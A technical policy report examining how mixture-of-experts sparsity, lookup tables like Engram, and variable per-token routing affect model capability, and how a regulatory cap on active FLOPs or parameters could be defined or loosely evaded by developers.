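To test recall, the researchers had models memorise phone books of 100,000 to 3 million entries, each a made-up five-letter name with an eight-digit number. They recorded the largest book from which a model could reproduce at least 90% of the numbers exactly. Sparse models did as well as dense models with the same total parameters, however few weights were active. One sparse model with 42 million active parameters beat a dense model with ten times as many.

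The reasoning task was to find the shortest path between two points in a network of 50 points. Each model trained on a million such networks and then had to solve new ones. Adding experts did not consistently improve accuracy, but wider models did better. Accuracy followed the active parameter count more closely than the total.

The paper also gives a mathematical reason for each result. For memorisation, suppose a model must learn an arbitrary yes-or-no label for each of n examples. There are 2ⁿ ways to assign the labels, and a model with W weights of c bits each can represent at most 2^(cW) functions, so it needs at least n/c weights. A sparse model must store about as many, but it can spread the examples over its experts and use only about √(nm) weights on each example, where m is the length of the list of numbers that represents a token. With a billion examples and m = 1,000, that is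 about a million active weights, compared with about a billion for a dense model (ignoring constants and logarithms).

The reasoning result concerns whether a network has a two-step route from a given start to a given destination, which is a simpler problem than finding the shortest path. A model has to combine the connections at the start with those at the destination. In a one-layer model, attention first packs this information into a list of numbers whose length is the model's width, and the expert receives only that list. If the list is too short, it loses information that no number of experts can recover.

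A dense model can solve the problem if its width equals the number of points in the network. A sparse model with K experts and the same total number of weights must be narrower by a factor of √K, so with 64 experts it has an eighth of the width. Once K exceeds roughly the square of the logarithm of the input length, the sparse model is too narrow to solve the problem.

This proof covers a single layer that answers at once. A model with many layers, or one that writes down intermediate steps, can combine the information in stages. The proof is also about width, which differs from the active count because running more experts per token raises the active count without changing the width. In the path-finding experiment, every sparse model had the same depth and ran two experts per token, so width and active parameters rose together and the results can't separate their effects.

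Jelassi and colleagues then trained larger models, some on about 65 billion tokens of ordinary text and others on a similar amount of mathematics. At the same total size, sparse models roughly matched dense ones on questions about facts but did worse on common sense and mathematics. The sparse models also had a larger gap between their performance on maths problems seen in training and on new ones, which suggests that they relied more on memory.

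### When extra experts make a model worse at maths

*Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2025) found that extra experts can hurt performance, whereas in the path-finding task they only stopped helping. The models had 16 layers, widths of 512, 1,024 or 2,048, between 8 and 256 experts per layer, and k from 2 to 16. All the models in the main experiment were trained on the same 125 billion tokens: roughly 43 billion of web text, 32 billion of mathematics, 49 billion of scientific and reference text, and 1 billion of code.

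Adding experts steadily lowered the training loss and improved results on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, and HellaSwag, where a model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage. (The paper counts both as recall, though Jelassi and colleagues put HellaSwag under common sense.) But on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and GSM-Plus, a harder variant, results improved at first, then got worse even as the training loss kept falling.

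When few weights were active, sparser models did better on maths as well as recall, but denser models did better on maths when many were active. The researchers also varied width and k separately and found that k made little difference as long as the active count stayed the same. That favours the active count over width alone as the explanation, at least for these tasks.

They also looked at the number of training tokens per total parameter. Maths accuracy peaked at about 20 tokens per parameter, or about 6 billion total parameters for 125 billion tokens. Some of their models were much larger. Going by the published dimensions, the experts in a model with a width of 2,048 and 128 experts per layer hold about 52 billion weights, which leaves about 2.4 tokens per weight. Each expert in such a model is trained on a small share of an already small supply of text. At a given number of tokens per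 parameter, models with a larger k still did better on maths.

Nakamura and colleagues tried several ways to remove the downturn:

- **Majority voting.** They generated 128 answers to each problem and kept the most common one. Accuracy rose, but the models with too many experts still did worse than those with fewer. As the number of answers increased, the decline eased for models with k = 8 and became steeper for those with k = 2.
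- **Reinforcement learning.** They trained the models further on GSM8K problems with rewards for correct answers, and in another run on a different set of maths problems. Scores rose and the downturn remained.
- **A larger k at inference.** Running more experts than the model had used in training gave occasional gains on single answers, but none that lasted once they added voting.

They also removed GSM8K-related material from the training data to check whether it had caused the pattern. The downturn remained for single answers and for voting, but the trends after reinforcement learning changed somewhat, so the evidence on reinforcement learning is weaker than the evidence on voting. The paper leaves that change for later work.

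Coding tests showed a similar shift toward denser models as the active size grew, but repeated training data may have affected the results. The researchers used 95 billion tokens of Python code in four passes over the same material. Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, later found that sparse models begin to suffer at four repetitions, while dense models with the same 80 million active parameters tolerate about eight. After 32 repetitions, the sparse models fell behind the dense ones. The damage depended on the total parameter count, so having many idle weights can be a weakness when data is short. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a model during training, reduced the problem, and with strong dropout sparse models beat dense ones even after more than 64 repetitions.

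The main maths experiment took its 125 billion tokens from a much larger collection, so repetition is unlikely to explain its result. Too little data per weight is a more plausible explanation, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that more training data could shift the best design toward sparser models, even for reasoning. When they trained one model on 1 trillion tokens, its GSM8K accuracy rose from 31.8% to 36.3%, a small gain they attribute to a shortage of good maths text in the larger dataset. But they trained only one design for that long, so the result can't show whether the best sparsity changed.

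A developer with enough data might never reach the downturn. At 20 tokens per total parameter, a model of Kimi K3's size would need 56 trillion tokens. According to Solmaz's summary, Pope's lecture mentions a rumour that leading developers train on about 150 trillion. No experiment discussed here tested whether the ratio of 20 holds for models this large. If it does, and the rumour is right, these developers could add more experts before their models got worse at maths.

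### Models with the same loss

Adding experts lowers a model's loss, so a fair test of reasoning can also compare sparse and dense models with the same loss. Studies that make this comparison have reached conflicting results.

Nakamura and colleagues found that models with more active compute did better on maths at the same training loss. The learning rate and the initial weights also affected maths accuracy at a given loss, so sparsity is only one cause of such differences. Jelassi and colleagues, by contrast, found that sparse and dense models with equal perplexity did about equally well on reasoning tests, and that the sparse models did better on tests of factual knowledge.

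Abnar and colleagues' results lie between these two. At equal loss, sparsity made little difference on tests of language understanding, common sense or world knowledge. Denser models did better on reading comprehension, where a model answers questions about a given passage. The researchers suspected that sparse models did too little computation per token for such tasks. They describe this as a weakness in reasoning, but their evidence comes from reading comprehension.

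To see whether more computation at inference would help, Abnar and colleagues had existing Qwen1.5 models solve GSM8K problems with worked answers of different lengths. Accuracy rose with length for every model, from about 20% to 70% for the largest dense model (14 billion parameters) and from 1% to 5% for the smallest (0.5 billion). The one sparse model gained more per written word than a dense model with the same active size would have. The researchers concluded that sparse models benefit more from written reasoning. But larger dense models also gained more per word, so the sparse model may have behaved like a somewhat larger dense one. Either way, it partly made up for its small active size by writing more, which a per-token cap would allow.

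### Why gpt-oss can't settle it

OpenAI released two open-weight models on the same day in 2025, which might seem to offer a test on a larger scale. Ruiloba Portilla compared them:

| | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 21 billion | 117 billion | 5.6 |
| Active parameters | 3.6 billion | 5.1 billion | 1.4 |
| Training compute | | | 9 |

The larger model scored higher at every number of inference tokens, but how much it gained from longer reasoning, compared with the smaller model, varied widely between tests. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained about five times as much per extra token as the smaller model, while on tau2-bench the smaller model gained at least as much. The larger model tended to benefit more on harder tests.

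The larger model could have done better because of its idle weights, its active weights, its additional training or any combination of the three. The total count grew four times as much as the active count, but training compute grew even more, by a factor of nine. Since training compute is roughly proportional to active parameters times tokens, and active parameters grew by a factor of 1.4, the larger model would have trained on about 6.4 times as many tokens if the whole difference came from ordinary training and not from reinforcement learning.

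We also can't tell from this pair whether too many experts hurt reasoning. By the same estimate, the larger model had slightly more training data per total parameter than the smaller one, whereas Nakamura and colleagues saw maths performance get worse when total parameters grew and the data did not. To isolate the effect of the total count, OpenAI would have had to train two models with the same active size on the same data and change only the number of experts.

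### How far does the slogan hold?

These results are often reduced to the slogan that knowledge follows total parameters and reasoning follows active ones. How well the slogan fits the results depends partly on what the researchers held equal.

| Study | Held equal | Recall | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jelassi and colleagues | Total parameters | About the same | Dense better |
| Jelassi and colleagues | Perplexity | Sparse better | About the same |
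| Abnar and colleagues | Loss | About the same | Dense better on reading comprehension |
| Nakamura and colleagues | Active parameters and data | Sparse better | Sparse better at small active sizes, denser better at large ones |

The evidence supports the first half of the slogan. No study in the table found that a sparse model recalled fewer facts than a dense one of the same total size, and the counting argument explains why idle weights should be enough to store facts. But how much of the available storage a model fills depends on its training. When Nakamura and colleagues trained one model on eight times as much data, its TriviaQA score rose from 27.9% to 53.5%, although its active and total parameter counts stayed the same.

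The claim that reasoning depends on active parameters is only partly right. Adding experts while keeping the active count fixed improved maths at first, then harmed it once there was too little data per weight. Some lookup tables, which add almost no arithmetic, have also improved both reasoning and recall. It is more accurate to say that reasoning needs active computation and enough data for the total size, and benefits from idle weights when it has both. The common rule of thumb, the geometric mean of active and total parameters, doesn't account for data.

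A cap on active FLOPs would limit a model's reasoning more than its knowledge. A developer with plenty of data could still improve reasoning by adding experts, though how much is uncertain for models of current size. *Slicing and Dicing* and the studies by Liew and colleagues and Wan and colleagues base their main conclusions on loss, and Wan and colleagues say it is unresolved whether the designs with the lowest loss also perform best on actual tasks.

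That gap matters most for silent reasoning. OpenAI's researchers found that models with lower perplexity reason better without a chain of thought, and extra experts lower perplexity without adding active FLOPs. If lowering perplexity this way also improves reasoning, a developer could increase silent reasoning under a strict cap on active FLOPs. There is some reason to expect a smaller gain, because Nakamura and colleagues' sparser models were worse at maths than denser ones with the same loss. To test this directly, researchers could train several models with the same active size and ample data, varying only the number of experts, and measure how hard a problem each can solve without a chain of thought.

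## How can a model grow under a cap on active FLOPs?

Under a cap on active FLOPs, a developer can make a model more capable by adding experts or lookup tables, which store more weights while adding little or no arithmetic per token. Controlled experiments with models of up to about 70 billion parameters have found that both improve reasoning as well as knowledge. The gains shrink with each addition, and storage can't replace all of a model's computation. A loosely written cap would also let developers leave some arithmetic out of the count, especially attention over long texts.

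### Why count active FLOPs at all?

Active FLOPs measure the work a model does, including each repeat of a layer, and the count is the same on any chip. A developer can calculate them from the model's dimensions before training.

Active FLOPs only partly predict training speed. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) describes an earlier sparse model from Marin, an open model-development project funded by a nonprofit. In theory, the model should have trained 6.7 times as fast as Marin's dense recipe, but it trained 3.6 times as fast on the chips Marin used. Time spent exchanging data between chips is a common reason for such a gap.

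In *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team explains that attention over the whole text dominates the workload when a model reads a long prompt, while memory traffic dominates when it writes. At inference, active FLOPs are therefore a better measure of the workload for reading than for writing, provided they include attention.

### More experts, same arithmetic

Moonshot AI's researchers tested how much adding experts helps when the arithmetic per token stays the same. In the small models described in *Kimi K2*, every token used eight routed experts and one shared expert, while the number of routed experts per layer varied. The paper defines sparsity as total experts divided by active experts, so "sparsity 48" means that 8 of 384 experts run. Adding experts consistently lowered the loss. The table shows how much training compute each design needed to reach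 a loss of 1.5, relative to the design with 384 experts.

| Routed experts per layer | Experts run per token | Relative training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 8 | 1.69 |
| 128 | 8 | 1.39 |
| 256 | 8 | 1.15 |
| 384 | 8 | 1 |

Each doubling of the number of experts from 64 to 256 cut the compute by 17% to 18%. But each doubling adds twice as many experts as the one before, so the saving per added expert keeps falling.

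A developer under an inference cap could keep the training budget the same and use the saving to lower the loss. If the saving of a factor of 1.69 came equally from active weights and training tokens, as the Chinchilla rule implies, going from 64 to 384 experts would be worth only roughly as much as 30% more active weights.

The experiments went up to 512 experts, but Moonshot AI chose 384 for Kimi K2 because higher sparsity makes the infrastructure more complex. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts but more active parameters than Kimi K2, partly because it has twice as many attention heads.

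Marin ran into a similar practical limit. *Expert parallelism at hero scale* (Wojdyla, 2026) explains that Marin first planned a model with 360 billion total and about 23 billion active parameters, the largest that would fit in one rack of chips with its usual training method. Training takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter, and under that method every chip also gathers a layer's expert weights before using them. Marin switched to expert parallelism, which keeps each expert on its assigned chip and sends tokens to it. That made room for 535 billion total parameters, about 50% more, with the same active size.

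The finished design runs 8 of 384 routed experts and two shared experts on each token. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that it completed pretraining on 18 trillion tokens on 5 November 2026. Marin trained the larger design instead of the smaller one, so the run shows that a developer can add 175 billion idle weights without using more active ones, but not how much the added weights helped. The rule that Liew and colleagues fitted to much smaller models would predict a loss about 1% lower than the smaller design's.

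Another Marin model, Snowball, seems to show a much larger gain from sparsity. It has 67 billion total and 2 billion active parameters. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) reports that Snowball's base version beat Marin's older 32-billion-parameter model on the tests published with that model. Snowball has a sixteenth of the older model's active parameters and took a tenth of the training FLOPs. But Marin had also improved its training methods between the two models, so the gain can't all be attributed to sparsity.

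Adding experts brings diminishing returns. In experiments at Meituan, a Chinese delivery company that also develops language models, the loss fell linearly with the logarithm of the ratio of total to active parameters. At high ratios, a developer therefore needs many more experts for the same improvement, as Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models*. Nakamura and colleagues also found that adding experts without enough training data can make a model worse at maths.

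### How a lookup table works

A lookup table can add weights to a model with even less compute than experts need. When the router picks an expert, the model does arithmetic with all of that expert's weights, but it only reads a few rows of a table. The rows it reads depend on the last few tokens of the text.

In *Qwen4's 35B is really about 55B*, Kellogg (2026) gives the example of a model that has just read "New York City". The steps below follow Engram, a design that researchers at DeepSeek and Peking University published in January 2026 (Cheng, Tian et al., *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*).

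1. The model takes the last two tokens, "York City", and the last three, "New York City". Engram first merges tokens that differ only in details such as capital letters or a leading space, which shrinks a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens by 23%.
2. A hash function, a fixed formula with nothing to learn, turns each phrase into a row number. Engram applies several hash functions to each phrase.
3. The model fetches the vector (list of numbers) stored in each of those rows and joins the vectors end to end. Training determines what the vectors contain.
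4. A gate decides how much of the result to use. Two small matrices turn the fetched vector into a key k and a value v. The model compares the key with h, the token's current list of numbers, which already includes information from earlier text.

The gate and the update are

$$\alpha = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\hat h \cdot \hat k}{\sqrt d}\right), \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h + \alpha v$$

where the hats mean that the model has rescaled h and k to a standard size, d is their length, and σ maps any number to the range between 0 and 1. If the stored vector doesn't fit the context, α is close to 0 and the model mostly ignores it. (Engram also blends the results from neighbouring positions, which the formula leaves out.)

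The hash is necessary because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows 16 billion pairs and about 2 quadrillion triples, far too many for each to have its own row. Liu and colleagues use a simple hash. Suppose the vocabulary has only 100 tokens, "York" is number 17, "City" is number 42 and the table has 1,009 rows. "York City" becomes 17 × 100 + 42 = 1,742. Dividing by 1,009 leaves a remainder of 733, so the model reads row 733.

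Tokens 7 and 33 also map to row 733, so the two phrases share a vector, which makes that vector harder to learn. A second table with 1,013 rows separates them, because the first phrase maps to row 729 and the other to row 733. Two phrases are therefore unlikely to share all their rows when each phrase is hashed several times.

Each lookup reads only a tiny fraction of the table. Alibaba's Qwen4-35B-A3B hashes each of the two phrases eight ways and reads 16 rows of 128 numbers, according to Kellogg. That is 2,048 of the table's 20.5 billion parameters, or one in ten million. The small matrices do some arithmetic, but the amount doesn't increase with the number of rows in the table. A server can also work out the row numbers from the text in advance, so the table can sit in slower memory.

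### Do lookup tables make a model better at reasoning?

Cheng and colleagues compared two models, each with 26.7 billion total and 3.8 billion active parameters, trained on the same 262 billion tokens. One had 72 routed experts per layer. The other had 55 and used the 5.7 billion parameters this freed for Engram tables.

Meituan ran a similar test at a larger scale. LongCat-Flash-Lite has 68.5 billion parameters, 31.4 billion of them in lookup tables. The number it uses per token varies from 2.9 to 4.5 billion because its router can also choose experts that do no arithmetic. Liu and colleagues trained a second model with extra experts in place of the lookup tables, and compared the two after 1.3 trillion training tokens. The table gives the scores for tests that both studies used. MMLU has exam questions in many subjects, BBH has difficult reasoning tasks, and DROP has questions about a passage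 that often require calculation.

| Test | DeepSeek, experts only | With Engram | Meituan, experts only | LongCat-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57.4 | 60.4 | 64.8 | 64.0 |
| BBH | 50.9 | 55.9 | 38.5 | 43.7 |
| DROP | 55.7 | 59.0 | 47.9 | 52.4 |
| GSM8K | 58.4 | 60.6 | 50.0 | 50.5 |

The Engram paper's abstract reports a 3.4-point gain on MMLU, but its detailed results show a gain of 3.0. Engram also raised the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, by 2.4 points. LongCat-Flash-Lite outscored its twin on 9 of 11 tests.

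Surprisingly, BBH scores rose by about 5 points in both studies, while Engram added only 1.9 points on the factual questions in TriviaQA. Cheng and colleagues argue that a model without tables uses its early layers to work out what familiar phrases mean, and that a lookup frees those layers for other work. When they compared the two models' internal states, layer 5 of the Engram model most resembled about layer 12 of the model without tables. If this explanation is right, a cap on opaque serial depth would also miss most of the gain, because a lookup adds few sequential operations.

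The tables hold much of the model's knowledge. With Engram's output switched off, the trained model kept 29% of its TriviaQA score but 81% to 93% of its reading comprehension scores. This is a harsh test because the model had never trained without the tables, but the difference between the two kinds of task is large.

Alibaba's Qwen Team got less favourable results when it kept the total size fixed and moved 10%, 25% or 50% of the parameters from experts to tables. The loss was lowest at 25%, but the benchmark scores showed no clear improvement over experts alone.

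A developer under a cap on active FLOPs wouldn't have to give up any experts, however, because the cap doesn't limit total size. Experiments that add tables to an unchanged model are therefore more relevant. Cheng and colleagues added tables with up to about 13 billion parameters to a model with 3 billion total parameters and 568 million active ones. The loss kept falling along a power law as the tables grew, so each doubling of their size reduced it by a predictable amount.

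The Qwen Team also tried this, with tables from 20 to 200 times the size of the normal vocabulary. The loss fell with each increase in table size, from 1.585 with no table to 1.526 with the largest, but most of the benefit on maths came from the smallest table. GSM8K rose from 59.2 to 65.1 with that table, then slipped to 63.0 with the largest. Scores on Chinese exam questions kept rising, from 66.9 to 74.9 on one test. A bigger table can therefore lower the loss by adding knowledge without further improving reasoning.

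### How much computation can a table replace?

The Engram researchers also looked for the best split between experts and tables at a fixed total size, with about ten times as many total as active parameters. The loss followed a U-shaped curve and was lowest when tables took 20% to 25% of the inactive parameters. In the larger of two sets of models, that split reduced the loss to 1.7109, from 1.7248 with experts alone. With about 60% in tables, the model was only as good as one with experts alone. Beyond that it was worse, and the researchers concluded that in this range "memory cannot replace computation".

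The U-shape helps a developer divide a fixed amount of storage between experts and tables. It doesn't set a ceiling on growth under a cap on active FLOPs, because a developer could add both. Each extra table parameter eventually adds little, which limits that strategy.

Kocur (2026) measured this in *Bigger Model or Bigger Table?* with a different lookup design called Chorus. The experiments used dense models of 16 million to 349 million parameters and Polish texts printed before 1918. For each model with tables, Kocur worked out how large a plain model would need to be to reach the same loss.

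| Size without tables | Parameters added, as a multiple of that size | Equivalent plain model |
|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 1.09 | 21 million |
| 47 million | 1.09 | 61 million |
| 47 million | 21.7 | 81 million |
| 107 million | 1.09 | 129 million |
| 349 million | 1.09 | 404 million |

Adding tables that roughly doubled the size of the 47-million-parameter model helped as much as adding 29% more ordinary parameters. Tables nearly 22 times the model's size helped as much as 72% more. With these largest tables, the model had 1.07 billion parameters in total and still did worse than a plain model with 107 million. Equal-size tables also helped less as the models grew, matching 16% more ordinary parameters at 349 million.

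Processing the vectors fetched from these tables added 7% to the training FLOPs per token, so under a strict cap the developer would have to make the rest of the model slightly smaller. Even so, models with equal-size tables needed 8% to 19% fewer FLOPs per token than plain models with the same loss.

Kocur also found that tables looked more useful when both kinds of model trained with the same learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights. Choosing the best rate for each cut the benefit at 47 million parameters by about a third. Cheng and colleagues measured the U-shaped curve using identical settings for all their models, which could have affected the result.

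Results from small models may not hold for large ones. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, tables lost their advantage over experts once a model with 280 million active parameters had more than 30 times as many in total. A wider model with 1.3 billion active parameters still benefited from tables at 50 times. Greater depth, by contrast, reduced the advantage. The researchers recommend putting no more than half of a model's parameters in tables.

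The released models below stay within that limit. The figures for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash come from Unsloth's guide to running the model, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, and from *DeepSeek V4.1重回国产一哥！全新架构非对称Transformer，Engram用上了*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

| Model | Parameters outside the tables | Parameters in tables | Share in tables | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Lite | 37.1 billion | 31.4 billion | 46% | 2.9 to 4.5 billion |
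| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 125 billion | 51 billion | 29% | 6 billion |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | 196 billion | 26% | 8 billion reading, 16 billion writing |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | 35 billion | 20.5 billion | 37% | about 3 billion |

### Better designs

Some improvements barely change either parameter count. The Qwen Team used four parallel copies of the residual stream, which carries a token's numbers from layer to layer, and let each layer combine them with a few learned weights. In models with 25 billion total and 3 billion active parameters, this raised the average score on nine tests from 50.9 to 52.5. It added almost no arithmetic but increased memory traffic. A more elaborate version with learned gates reached 54.7.

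Together, such changes let a new model roughly match an older one with far fewer parameters. The base version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next beat Alibaba's previous flagship on eight of 14 tests and trailed by at most 2.6 points on the others. It has about a third of the flagship's 17 billion active parameters and, even including its tables, less than half of the flagship's 397 billion total parameters. A fixed cap on either count would have become much looser within one generation of models.

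### What the active count leaves out

Developers define active parameters in different ways, so a cap that relied on their published counts would allow some arithmetic to go uncounted.

**Embeddings and the output layer.** Wan and colleagues leave out embeddings, the vectors in the vocabulary table, which makes sense for the input. But some models reuse this table as their output layer, which multiplies by every weight in it to score the possible next tokens. The shared table holds 20% of the parameters in Kocur's smallest model and 3% in the 349-million-parameter one. Exempting embeddings could therefore leave the output layer's computation uncounted.

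If a rule counted only the experts that the router picks, it would omit about 12 billion parameters in Kimi K3's shared experts. A developer could then make the shared experts larger without raising the count.

Many models include a drafting module, a small component that guesses several tokens ahead for the main model to check, which speeds up writing. Kellogg notes that Qwen4-35B-A3B has one with 2 billion parameters, listed separately. When the main model rejects a guess, the arithmetic used for it doesn't lead to any output token, so a cap needs a rule for counting that arithmetic.

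DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 40 layers, but most tokens in a long prompt pass through only the first 20, so the model has a lower active parameter count for input than for output. If 90% of the tokens in a task are input, it uses an average of 8.8 billion active parameters per token. A cap on the average could therefore allow a model that uses nearly twice that average for each token it generates.

The largest omission is the part of attention that grows with the length of the text. For a new token that follows t tokens of text, the total in standard designs is about

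$$F(t) \approx 2N_{\text{active}} + 2\,L\,H\,(d_k + d_v)\,t$$

where L is the number of layers, H is the number of attention heads in each, and d_k and d_v are how many numbers a head compares and mixes for each earlier token.

Kimi K2 has 61 layers with 64 heads each. If its heads have the same dimensions as Kimi K3's, 192 and 128, each earlier token adds about 2.5 million FLOPs. After 128,000 tokens, attention takes 3.2 × 10¹¹ FLOPs per token, about five times the 6.5 × 10¹⁰ from the active weights. Moonshot AI's paper *Kimi K2* reports that doubling the number of heads increases inference FLOPs by 83% at that length, and the same calculation also gives 83%.

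Suppose a cap allowed 10¹¹ FLOPs per token. Kimi K2 would comply at any text length if the rule counted only two FLOPs per active parameter, even though it would use nearly four times the limit after 128,000 tokens. If the rule counted all the arithmetic, the model would comply only for texts of up to about 14,000 tokens.

Attention matters for shorter texts too, especially in small models. The designs that Wan and colleagues tested on texts of 8,192 tokens used 7 to 17 FLOPs per active parameter, while the usual rule for training assumes 6. Two models with the same number of active parameters could therefore differ by a factor of 2.4 in the FLOPs they use.

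A developer would gain little from filling this gap with more attention heads. When Moonshot AI doubled the number of heads, the loss fell by only 0.5% to 1.2%. The gap is more useful for handling long texts, though some newer designs need much less arithmetic for them. In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, three-quarters of the layers keep a running summary of fixed size, and the rest look at about 2,048 selected earlier tokens rather than all the earlier text. Selecting those tokens still takes some arithmetic that grows with the length of the text.

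To close these gaps, a regulator could apply the cap to all the arithmetic needed to produce one output token after a stated length of text, including attention, shared experts, the output layer and any drafting. A developer could still add idle experts or rows to a lookup table.

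## What if the router decides how much to compute for each token?

In some mixture-of-experts models, the router can run more experts on one token than on another, so the active parameter count varies by token. A cap then has to specify whether it limits the maximum for any token or the average over a stated set of tokens. The maximum is only 16% above the average in LongCat-Flash, the model with the most detailed public account of such a router, but it can be several times the average in other designs.

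### Experts that do nothing

Meituan LongCat Team's *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes a model with 560 billion total parameters in 28 layers. Each layer has 512 ordinary experts and 256 zero-computation experts, which return their input unchanged and require no arithmetic. The router picks 12 of these 768 experts for each token. If seven of the picks are ordinary experts, the layer computes those seven and adds five weighted copies of the input to the result.

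On average, about 8 of the 12 picks are ordinary experts. The model uses between 18.6 and 31.3 billion active parameters per token, with a mean of about 27 billion. These figures follow from the model's dimensions. If each expert has three matrices of 6,144 by 2,048, as is usual, it holds about 38 million weights, which makes 1.06 billion over 28 layers. A token's active count in billions is then

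$$N_{\text{active}} \approx 18.6 + 1.06\,r$$

where r is the number of ordinary experts it uses per layer, averaged over the layers. Setting r to 0, 8 and 12 gives 18.6, 27.1 and 31.3. The published limits therefore match the extremes of the design, and a token reaches the upper one only if all 336 of its picks, 12 in each of 28 layers, are ordinary experts.

Few tokens may come close to that. During training, the standard deviation of the number of ordinary experts per token rose to about 3. It would be 1.6 if each pick independently had a two-thirds chance of being ordinary, so the router does treat tokens differently. If 3 is the standard deviation within a layer, the standard deviation over the whole model depends on whether the same tokens get many experts in every layer. It would be about 3.2 billion parameters if each token got the same number of experts in every layer, but only 0.6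 billion if the numbers varied independently between layers, because high and low numbers would mostly cancel out.

### What holds the average at 27 billion?

Left to itself, the model uses zero-computation experts too little, according to the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report*. Meituan therefore adds a correction, or bias, to each expert's score when the router makes its picks. After each training step, the bias of ordinary expert i changes by

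$$\Delta b_i = \mu\left(\frac{K_e}{K}\cdot\frac{1}{N} - \frac{T_i}{K\,T_{\text{all}}}\right)$$

where K is the number of picks (12), K_e is the intended number of ordinary experts among them (8), N is the number of ordinary experts (512), T_i is the number of tokens that expert i received, T_all is the number of tokens in the training batch, and μ sets the size of the adjustment.

In a batch of a million tokens, each ordinary expert should receive 8/512 of them, or 15,625. An expert that received 20,000 gets a lower bias, so it receives fewer tokens in the next batch. If all 512 ordinary experts receive their target share, each token uses 8 of them on average, and the remaining picks go to zero-computation experts, whose biases never change. After about 20 billion tokens of training, the average in every layer had settled to within 1% of 8.

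This controller works on the average over a whole training batch, which mixes many texts. A separate training penalty discourages extreme imbalance within a single text but does not prevent it. The report describes both as parts of training. In a finished model the biases are fixed, and the routing formula for one token does not depend on how many experts earlier tokens used. The only hard limit on a user's request is 12 picks per layer, so nothing prevents a request from averaging well above 27 billion active parameters.

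### Which tokens get more

The average varies with the text. In tests on several benchmarks, LongCat-Flash consistently ran more ordinary experts on English than on Chinese or mathematics. A regulator who measured the average on English text would get a higher figure than one who used maths problems.

The appendix to the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* also shows the allocation word by word for a few passages. In the first layer, articles, conjunctions, prepositions, numbers and punctuation marks get fewer experts. The pattern in the last layer is less clear, though in the Chinese passage the tokens just before punctuation marks tend to get fewer. Meituan's researchers suggest that early layers respond to a token's meaning and later ones to how hard the next token is to predict. This hypothesis is based on a handful of examples. The low figure for mathematics also doesn't fit a simple rule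 that harder subjects get more computation.

### Lower loss for the same average

Some tokens are much easier to predict than others. Small drafting models, for example, correctly predict most of a large model's easy tokens. The router can save computation on those tokens and use it on harder ones.

Meituan tested this with two smaller models. One ran 8 experts on every token and had 6 billion active parameters. The other picked 12 experts per token, including some zero-computation experts, so its active parameters varied between 4.2 and 7.0 billion. It used an average of 8 ordinary experts per token, to within 1%, so both models did nearly the same amount of arithmetic. The variable model had a consistently lower validation loss (loss on text kept out of training).

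Under a cap on the mean, these two models would count as equal, although the variable one predicts text better. A cap of 6 billion on the maximum would allow only the fixed one. The test measured only loss, so it doesn't show whether the variable model also reasons better. It also didn't include a fixed model with 7 billion active parameters, which would be the fair comparison under a cap on the maximum. Because the router avoids zero-computation experts unless the controller pushes it towards them, running all 12 ordinary experts would probably lower the loss further. Under a cap on the maximum, a developer's only reason to skip experts would then be to save money.

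### What "about 48 billion active" means

Meituan's newer models also vary their computation, but their headline figures don't show it. The download page for Meituan's *LongCat-2.0* lists 1.6 trillion total parameters and about 48 billion active per token, with no range. On launch day, 杨 (2026) reported in *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布* that the active count ranged from 33 to 56 billion and averaged 48 billion. The average is 65% of the way up that range, much as in LongCat-Flash, which suggests that about two-thirds of the picks are again ordinary experts. Zero-computation experts save work in operation because tokens sent to them skip both the arithmetic and the transfer between chips.

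The successor, LongCat-2.5, has the same two headline figures, according to 每日经济新闻's *美团技术团队发布LongCat-2.5* (2026). By contrast, LMSYS's guide to serving LongCat-Flash, *LongCat-Flash* (2025), gives the minimum, maximum and mean for that model.

A headline figure can also be lower than the average. Liu and colleagues give the active parameter count of LongCat-Flash-Lite, the small model with large lookup tables, as about 3 billion, near the bottom of its range of 2.9 to 4.5 billion. If two-thirds of the router's picks are ordinary experts, the mean is about 4 billion. A rule that accepted the developer's single figure could therefore understate the average by a quarter and the maximum by a third.

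### Maximum, mean or percentile?

The maximum is the easiest of the three to establish. A developer can calculate it before training from the number of picks and the size of each expert, and it doesn't depend on what users type. It overstates the usual amount of computation, but no token can exceed it.

A cap on the mean limits the total instead. If a is the minimum, b the maximum and m the permitted mean, the largest share of tokens that can run at the maximum is

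$$p = \frac{m-a}{b-a}$$

If LongCat-Flash is permitted a mean of 27 billion active parameters per token, 66% of tokens can run at the maximum of 31.3 billion, provided that all the others run at the minimum of 18.6 billion ((27 − 18.6) ÷ (31.3 − 18.6) ≈ 0.66).

A cap on the mean doesn't limit the maximum. Suppose Meituan let the router choose up to 77 ordinary experts per layer, which would raise the maximum to about 100 billion active parameters. With the same minimum and the same permitted mean, about 10% of tokens could use all 100 billion. A developer could train the router to reserve that much computation for the steps in a problem that need it most.

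A percentile cap would require a given share of tokens, say 95%, to stay within a limit. It would allow rare peaks of any size. If 95% of tokens used 27 billion active parameters and the other 5% used 270 billion, the model would comply with a 95th-percentile cap of 27 billion while averaging about 39 billion. Under a cap on the mean, each high-compute token would at least leave less compute for the others.

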